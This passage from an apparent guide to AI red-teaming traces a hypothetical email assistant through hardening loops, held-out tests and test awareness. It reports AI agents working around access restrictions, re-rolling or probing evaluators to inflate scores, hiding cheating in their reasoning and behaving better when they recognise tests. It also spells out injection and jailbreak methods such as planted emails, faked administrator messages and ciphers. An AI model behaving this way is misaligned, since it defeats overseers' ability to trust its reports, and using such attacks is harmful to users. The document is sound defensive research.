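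The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports, among other cases, that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic rates these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal effects.

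Anthropic has since tightened its rules, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Outside partners must confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, keep cyber tests offline by default, define what the model may reach and monitor its actions continuously. In the company's own systems, an automatic check can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also has unreleased models search its virtual machines for ways out. Its review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources, but found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited.

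For the email assistant, these precautions are fairly easy to take. The developer can fill the mailbox with invented invoices and route all outgoing mail to a local server that records it without delivering it. Before each run, a script should try to contact an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it succeeds. The mail log and the switch that stops the test should both be on a machine outside that environment.

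## Running red-teaming as a continuous loop

Developers need to run red-teaming as a loop. Finding an attack on the email assistant is useful only if somebody fixes the weakness behind it and checks that the fix works. The assistant also changes whenever the developer updates the model or connects a new tool, and attackers adapt their methods to each fix.

### The procedure

One round for the email assistant could go like this:

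1. Find attacks. The red team, human or automated, attacks a copy of the current system. It chooses its own targets within the threat model, because the product team might steer it away from weak spots.
2. Confirm them. Someone outside the red team reruns each attack on fresh copies of the mailbox, checks the mail log and decides whether it counts.
3. Group them by cause. The engineers who built the assistant work out why each attack succeeded. The red team can reject a grouping by showing that the explanation doesn't fit.
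4. Choose a fix. The security lead decides what to change and by when. A crude fix, such as switching off forwarding, can go out at once while the engineers work on a better one.
5. Retest on variants. The red team attacks the repaired system with new versions of the attack and with the attacks from earlier rounds. Whoever wrote the fix does not choose the variants.
6. Check usefulness. The product team runs ordinary tasks and legitimate requests that look suspicious. If the assistant fails more of them than a limit set before the fix, the work goes back to step 4.
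7. Release. One named person with the power to delay the launch sees the results of steps 5 and 6, along with a list of unfixed attacks, and decides.
8. Watch live traffic. The operations team looks for attacks and for complaints about refusals, and can switch off a feature without asking permission.

A new round of red-teaming should start when an attack succeeds in live use, when the model, its tools or its permissions change, or when a stronger attacker becomes available. If none of these happens, a round should still start on a scheduled date.

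Grouping by cause is the easiest step to do badly. Suppose a round produces 40 confirmed attacks: 22 fake IT notices, 12 fake supplier queries and 6 calendar notes. Thirty of them, from all three groups, might work because the assistant trusts the sender's display name, and sorting the attacks by wording would hide that shared cause. Checking the sender's real address would stop those 30 and most rewordings of them, while a filter for fake IT notices would stop 22 attacks until somebody reworded them.

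### Rapid response from a few examples

In an early experiment, reported in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few of them. They studied this instead of trying to build a filter that resists every jailbreak. For each of six known jailbreak strategies, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these to update the defence, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions, such as one that used a different cipher.

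Peng and colleagues tested five methods of defending against attacks. With one example of each attack strategy, retraining the classifier that screens inputs cut the share of successful attacks by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, cut the success of attacks of the same kind by more than 93%, but its effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on altered versions. All five methods made the system refuse more ordinary requests, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals.

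The researchers prepared the altered attacks without reference to the updated filters, so nobody had a chance to study a new filter and work around it. The approach also assumes that somebody notices the first successful attacks. Suppose an injection reaches 20 mailboxes an hour, and the developer takes ten hours to notice it and two to update the filter. By then it has reached 240 mailboxes. Halving the update time would spare 20 of them, and halving the time to notice would spare 100. Even a fast response comes too late for the first victims, so the approach suits harms that require many successful requests better than harms that require only one.

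Companies have since adopted the idea. OpenAI described its work on the Atlas browser agent in 2025 as a "rapid response loop", and by mid-2026 it had a rapid response team for jailbreaks. The main change is that developers' own attackers now supply many of the examples, ideally before real attackers find them.

### Constitutional Classifiers, a loop driven by people

Three of the five researchers who wrote *Rapid Response* later worked on a series of classifiers at Anthropic. Human testers found most of the flaws in these classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic announced the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which used one classifier to screen what users sent to Claude and another to screen what Claude wrote. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that Claude generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. To cover a new kind of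 attack, the company could revise the list and generate new examples.

In the first round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic revised it and tested the new version on 10,000 artificially generated attacks. Its classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

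Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

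The challenge measured how long one fixed version of the classifiers lasts, because Anthropic left them unchanged throughout. In live use, it could have updated them after the first successful attack. Participants also had an automated grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find that out in a laboratory. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had stopped one question short of finishing.

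Further testing found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and have Claude reassemble them, or have Claude write its answer in a code that looked harmless when read without the question. These attacks made Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two suggested that attackers could find versions that weakened Claude less.

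*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses one cause of the problem, which is that the output classifier evaluated answers without the question. Its "exchange classifier" evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Adding the known code words to the filter would have been quicker, but attackers would have picked new ones. The exchange classifier required more computation, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that sends it only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

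The table compares the versions. A flaw is high-risk if an attack using it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old design | High-risk flaws found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
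| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less well supported, because it compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. In the 2026 comparison, the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

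The 1,736 hours of testing are weaker evidence of greater robustness than they might seem. At the old design's rate of 13 flaws in 695,000 attempts, we'd expect 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance is 48%, so we can't conclude from these figures that the final version is more robust than the one before it. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

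### Atlas and GPT-Red, loops driven by a trained attacker

An automated attacker can run many more rounds than people can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early form of such a loop. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's trained attacker found an attack in which an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send her chief executive a resignation letter. When she later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the letter.

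After the attacker discovered a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The company also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. It said it could feed the methods of real attackers into the same loop. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so we can't tell how much it helped.

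GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much larger version. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker earns reward only for causing valid failures, and the defenders earn it for resisting attacks and finishing their task. In an agentic setting, the attacker can usually change one tool response or a few unprivileged files.

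For jailbreaks, the attacker's reward depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker could otherwise earn a high reward by pasting forbidden material into the prompt and asking for a translation, so Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, as well as any that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

Training against varied defenders kept the attacker from relying on one trick. In one experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen models, and the researchers took the attacks that beat each model and tried them on the other eight. These attacks often failed, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model. Defenders that trained against an attacker that learned also became more robust to held-out direct injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message, than defenders that trained against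 a prompted attacker that did not learn.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, using scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Being able to test attacks on the target probably explains part of this gap. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

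GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by faking the details that marked a message as coming from an administrator. Verifying administrators outside the model would stop this attack, whatever the message said.

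OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and kept GPT-Red for internal use. One class of attack imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

### What was new in the GPT-Red tests

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. The scenarios were held out, but the attacker was the one that had supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues report several other tests, which differ in how much was new to GPT-5.6:

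| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Who attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | The scenarios | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| Hard held-out attacks | Stronger attacks, other sets of tasks, or all of agentic coding | Mainly GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Copy of the competition | The scenarios | GPT-Red, trying attacks on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
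| Replay of the competition's attacks | The attacks and the attackers | People, who wrote them for older models | No attack succeeded |

For the stronger attacks in the second row, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This tests whether the model's defenses work beyond its training examples, but both halves share GPT-Red's patterns of attack. Holding out agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools, is a harder test because training included no injections from that kind of work. Some errors in these tests come from ambiguous tasks or faulty scoring, so even a perfect defender might not reach 100%.

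None of these tests measures how GPT-5.6 holds up against an unfamiliar attacker that adapts to it. The people in the last row were independent of GPT-Red but had no chance to adjust their attacks to GPT-5.6, and the attacker in the third row, which could adjust, was GPT-Red. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, which may explain part of its low success.

The evidence on usefulness is weaker still. Wallace and colleagues say that they tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal with specially designed tasks and that its normal capabilities were unaffected, but they publish no figures for the over-refusal tests. For prompt injection, the important cases are those where the material the assistant reads contains legitimate instructions. If a user asks the email assistant to follow the steps in her accountant's message, an assistant that has learned to ignore every instruction in an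 email won't do it. A developer who copies this method should count such failures and publish the number next to the attack success rate.

### Choosing a fix

The three main kinds of fix trade speed against breadth:

| Fix | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Usually slowest | Can extend to new attacks and to every product that uses the model | May change refusals and other behaviour |
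| Update a classifier | Faster | Covers the content it screens, until attackers find a disguise | Blocks some legitimate requests and adds computing cost |
| Change permissions | Often fastest | Covers every attack that needs the blocked action, however worded | Removes a function or interrupts the user |

Changing permissions is the only one of the three that doesn't require recognising the attack. If the mail server refuses to send attachments to unfamiliar addresses until the user approves, the invoices won't be sent without approval even if an injection completely fools the assistant. But the rule needs to be in code outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says its models follow a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which the company can change quickly without retraining. However, the model applies the policy itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 out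 of 1 on the general confirmation test.

Confirmation also depends on the user paying attention. Advice for Atlas users includes reading each confirmation request carefully, staying logged out of sites the task doesn't need, and giving narrow instructions. A user who has to approve fifty routine emails a day will probably stop reading the requests, so the developer should require confirmation only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

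Developers can update a classifier without changing the model, but they may have to rebuild it when the model changes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it has to train them separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. The new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. They also block some legitimate requests, which users can retry on a less capable model.

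Retraining followed in the next generation, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can raise or lower refusals, so a developer who looks at only one measure can misjudge the change. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless advanced questions appropriately, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its share of safe replies to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

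For the email assistant, it makes sense to use all three in turn. The developer can require approval for attachments to new addresses on the day of the discovery, update the classifier once the red team has written enough variants, and include the attacks in the next round of training. The developer can then relax the approval rule if the retest shows that the other two fixes work without it.

### How the loop goes wrong

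A developer under pressure to close a report will be tempted to block only the exact attack it describes. That attack's success rate then falls to zero even if the underlying weakness remains. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search produced one that barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and it succeeded on none after further fixes.

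That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards over several rounds, with OpenAI repairing them in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the exact policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer. Still, if each round produces a jailbreak similar to the last, the fixes are probably too narrow, and the developer should go back to step 3 and look for what the jailbreaks have in common.

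Old fixes can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose the email assistant depends on 30 earlier fixes, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing when the developer retrains the model. The chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. To catch such failures, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new rounds with its latest attackers. The regression tests should include several variants of each old attack, because a retrained model may still resist the original wording but fail on a variant. They should also include legitimate requests that an earlier fix wrongly blocked, since the same mistake can return.

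The easiest mistake to make is stopping when the developer's own attacker finds nothing more. During the bounty for the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, no single jailbreak got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the same system. Anvil, Anthropic's later automated attacker, beat most of the best human findings against the company's biological-weapons classifiers.

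When an attacker stops finding attacks that work, the developer can first test it against an older version of the assistant that it used to beat. If it fails there too, the attacker is broken or has lost its skills, and its failure against the new version isn't evidence that the new version is more robust. If it still beats the old version, the new one has improved against this attacker, and the next round needs a different attacker, such as a model from another company or people who haven't seen the earlier attacks. The person responsible for the release may reasonably launch before that round is finished if the remaining risk is small, but the red team should keep working after the launch.

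## Keeping some tests out of training

Each round of the loop leaves the developer with fewer tests that can reliably measure robustness. Once the engineers train the email assistant on 40 confirmed attacks, its score on those 40 will rise whether or not it has become more robust. The score also becomes unreliable, though more slowly, if the engineers don't train on the attacks but use them every week to decide which version to keep. To learn how the assistant will do against new attacks, the developer has to keep some good tests out of training and give up whatever the assistant could have learned from them.

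### How a score loses its meaning

The simplest cause is memorising the test. A model may have trained on the questions or near copies, and an agent with internet access may look up the answers. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models doing this. Testing a model on new questions quickly reveals memorising.

Held-out prompts don't help if the model has fitted the judge's quirks, because the same judge marks the new answers. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first tried two simple rewards, one of which scored how concerning the findings looked. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but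 they also had to include target models with no hidden misbehaviour to keep false alarms low.

A model can also learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. Its answers are then good on new questions and under any competent judge, and only its behaviour in ordinary use is worse. The three causes therefore leave different traces:

| What the model has learned | New questions, same judge | New questions, different judge | Ordinary use |
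|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions | Score falls | Score falls | Poor behaviour |
| The judge's quirks | Score stays high | Score falls | Poor behaviour |
| To behave well when tested | Score stays high | Score stays high | Poor behaviour |

Real improvement and test recognition both produce high scores in the two middle columns, so no amount of fresh testing can fully distinguish them.

### A working division

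The usual remedy is to divide the tests by what the developer uses them for:

| | Training attacks | Development tests | Acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach the defender | Choose between versions | Decide whether the chosen version is good enough |
| Who holds them | The engineers | A test team that returns scores but not questions | Someone who doesn't answer to the engineers |
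| How often they run | Constantly | On every candidate | Once, on the final candidate |
| When to retire them | When every version resists them | When their scores rise but scores on fresh attacks don't | As soon as someone opens them |

Developers can reuse an opened acceptance test as a development test or training material, and they can add old training attacks to the regression tests.

The developer should divide attacks by cause or tactic, because a random split puts near copies in both the training set and the acceptance test. If 22 of the 40 attacks are fake IT notices, a random split will make the acceptance test mostly measure whether the assistant recognises notices like the ones it trained on. Holding back all the calendar notes would make the test harder and more useful. The acceptance test should also use a judge that played no part in training.

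Arranging for outsiders to hold the tests is harder, since companies guard their unreleased models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of the four, the research group Transluce, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reviewing a company's tests is a weaker safeguard than holding a secret one, but a reviewer with enough access could check whether the engineers had already used the test that supports a release.

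### Why the best of twenty looks too good

Development scores mislead even when nobody cheats and no model memorises anything. Suppose the engineers train 20 versions of the assistant, all of which resist exactly 90% of attacks, and test each version on 200 attacks. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about

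$$90 + 1.87 \times 2.1 \approx 94\%$$

The winner appears to leak on 6% of attacks, but it actually leaks on 10%, like the other nineteen. Statisticians call this selection bias. A larger test reduces it. With 5,000 attacks per version, the winner would appear to leak on about 9.2%. Using the same 200 attacks for every version also helps, because the versions then tend to fail on the same hard attacks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the winner's apparent and actual leak rates shrinks from 4 points to 2.8.

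It still makes sense to choose the top scorer, since real versions differ in quality. If their true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. But it is a mistake to report the score that got it chosen. In the original example, 200 fresh attacks would give the chosen version a score of about 90%, usually between 86% and 94%. The engineers might then look for a fault that appeared between the two tests, when the first score was higher only by luck.

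Opening the acceptance test repeatedly brings the bias back. Suppose a version passes if it leaks on at most 14 of 200 attacks. A version that really leaks on 10% has about a 9% chance of passing. If the engineers respond to each failure with a small change that makes no real difference, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.093)^{10} \approx 62\%$$

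This happens even if the holder returns only "pass" or "fail", and exact scores leak more information. In an early Anthropic experiment with autonomous AI researchers, some agents worked out held-out answers by changing single responses and watching the score, according to the website Live in the Future. The holder can limit the leak by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting how many the developer used.

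### Automated researchers with a held-out benchmark

An AI agent can try hundreds of training methods in the time a person needs for a few, so it can overfit to the development tests much more easily. Chen, Wen and Kirchner handled this risk fairly well in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent the model to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores but never the test questions.

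For each fault, the agents optimised their methods on three to five public benchmarks, and the researchers kept a further one hidden. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if there is no improvement on even one benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by specialising in one. For prompt injection, the agents worked on two benchmarks, Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust, and the hidden one was InjecAgent, where the model has to use tools.

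On all ten faults, the method with the highest development score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, which they point out made it a validation set for the later tests. Their final check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. They had not used Petri to select any methods, and the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the variety of the development tests seems to have mattered.

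The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 human researchers, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, as in the calculation above, where the best of 150 equally good versions would score about 95%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The check for lost abilities was also weak, because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed it, even though their scores on a test of following instructions all fell, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for prompt injection.

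A monitor that read the agents' work after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had tested the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan, but only retesting put a method among the top three.

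In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri audit as the target. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Petri was now being used as a development test, so the 65% may be inflated by the same selection bias and can't serve as an independent check on the method.

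An earlier experiment suggests that benchmark results may not carry over to real products. Nine Claude instances greatly outperformed people at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes tests of the two best methods on held-out datasets. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models, the effect vanished, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

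### A smaller experiment that failed its own check

The blue-teaming experiment by Skye and Eam, published in November 2026, used a simpler division. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours to restore safe behaviour to a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its candidates on 338 development questions as often as it liked. Another 337 questions were held back until it had committed to one candidate. Skye and Eam also ruled out any candidate that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points.

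On the closed questions, the chosen candidate gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgements, compared with 470 for the starting model and 26 for Google's official release. But it refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgements (7.2%), while the starting model refused none. This exceeded the five-point limit, which the candidate had met on the development questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

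The miss may be partly due to chance. A model graded every question three times, so the 348 judgements cover only 116 harmless questions, which leaves a standard error of about 2.4 points. Both halves of the split came from the same two public benchmarks, XSTest and StrongREJECT, and the same model graded both. The closed half can therefore show whether the candidate memorised questions, but it is much less likely to show whether the candidate learned the benchmarks' style or the grader's preferences. Skye and Eam themselves recommend human review and unfamiliar kinds of scenario. If they reduced the refusals and ran the same 337 questions again, those questions would become a second development set.

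### When training hides the fault

Training against a check can produce a score that overstates progress. It can also leave the fault in place and make it harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. They then applied adversarial training, using other prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The models improved on those prompts, but in effect they had learned to recognise the real cue more precisely, and they still misbehaved when it appeared.

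A developer who knew only the attackers' prompts would have concluded that the training had worked. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a fault. It does show that a model can learn to resist the training attacks without improving at all on the case that matters.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a related problem in 2025 with models that reason in writing before they answer. A second model that read a coding model's reasoning was good at catching it when it cheated on its tasks. When the researchers trained the coding model with strong penalties for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but revealed the intention much less often. They therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning itself.

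This matters for how tests are divided because readable reasoning is hard to replace. The red team can write another 200 attacks in a week, but nobody knows how to produce a new version of the model's reasoning that training hasn't affected. Chen and colleagues could quote their agents' plans to rerun the same model because the agents had written the plans down, which nothing in the experiment penalised.

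### Models that recognise tests

Models have become much better at noticing when someone is testing them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run, and that some alignment training at least doubled it in OpenAI's o3 model. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

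OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and what each can miss. OpenAI accepts that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of The Decoder's coverage. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it does in daily use.

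Recognising a test is only a problem if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

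Anthropic has intervened more directly by suppressing a pattern in a Claude model's internal activity that represents being in a test, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, so the model's good record in the audits had depended partly on recognising them as tests.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, with the correct objective and a false one shifting the rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models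 that most often guessed the objective wrongly. These findings may also help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agents' behaviour as well as the benchmark.

Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge with access to the model's internal activity connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far those choices changed, or in which direction. The 43% therefore doesn't measure the share of results that were wrong.

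A short calculation shows what recognition could do to a clean result. Let $q$ be the chance, before the test, that the assistant has a serious fault, and $d$ the chance that the test reveals a fault if there is one. If a sound assistant always passes, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

With $q = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, the chance of a fault after a clean result is 1.1%. If a faulty assistant recognises the test 60% of the time and then behaves perfectly, the test reveals the fault only 36% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.9$), and a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to only 6.6%. If a faulty assistant always recognised the test, the chance would stay at 10%, however many questions the test contained.

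Developers can estimate the loss by running the same test with and without a statement of its purpose, and by comparing test results with similar decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also make tests more realistic and so harder to recognise, for example by using a copy of a consenting employee's working week instead of a mailbox full of identical invoices from "Company A".

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training text. This seems reasonable for acceptance tests, although Cam accepts that the case so far rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. Penalising a model for mentioning that it might be in a test looks much riskier. For the reason Baker and colleagues found, the model could stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. Schoen and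 Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that researchers still have a chance to study this behaviour directly in current models, and such a penalty might end it.

### Is it wasteful to hold back a good check?

A developer could object that a test kept out of training protects nobody. If the acceptance test reveals that the assistant leaks invoices through calendar notes, training the assistant on those notes helps users more than keeping the test unused. OpenAI describes a case where fixing the fault was clearly right. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

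The objection is right about faults that somebody has already found. The developer should fix them and accept that the test can no longer be held out. The objection is a much weaker argument for training on every test from the start. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, one example of each jailbreak strategy was enough to block most new attacks of the same kind, so training on a twentieth fake IT notice probably teaches the assistant little. That notice is more useful as a test of whether what the assistant learned generalises.

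Withholding examples from training is a bigger loss when they are scarce. If a developer has found only six real attacks through calendar notes in live use, reserving three for testing halves the training material. The developer could instead save all six for the test and train on artificial attacks that imitate them without copying them closely.

Developers should therefore train more freely on checks that are easier to replace. Attack prompts are easy to replace, so most of them can go into training. A secret set of realistic mailboxes takes weeks to build, so it deserves stricter limits, and the developer should start building a new set before anyone opens the old one. The model's visible reasoning has no replacement, so the developer would do better to read it for signs of a fault, then trace and fix the cause, without rewarding the model for reasoning that looks cleaner.

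## Measuring whether the result is robust

Even a carefully guarded acceptance test contains attacks written before the assistant was finalised. Real attackers can study the final version, see what it blocks and try something else. The same defence often looks excellent in a static test, which replays fixed attacks, and poor in an adaptive one, which lets attackers adjust to the defence.

### Why a list of old attacks overstates robustness

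Published attacks stop working as developers train new models to resist them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, the static attack worked only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to succeed. People who design defences also know the standard attacks and may tune a defence to them without meaning to.

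Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Their automated attackers worked in a loop, proposing inputs, scoring how close each came to success, and using the best ones to write the next batch. One attacker trained by reinforcement learning, another had a language model rewrite promising attempts, and another followed gradients. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives examples of the four types of defence:

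| Defence | How it works | Static or originally reported result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | As low as 1% of attacks succeeded | Above 95% succeeded |
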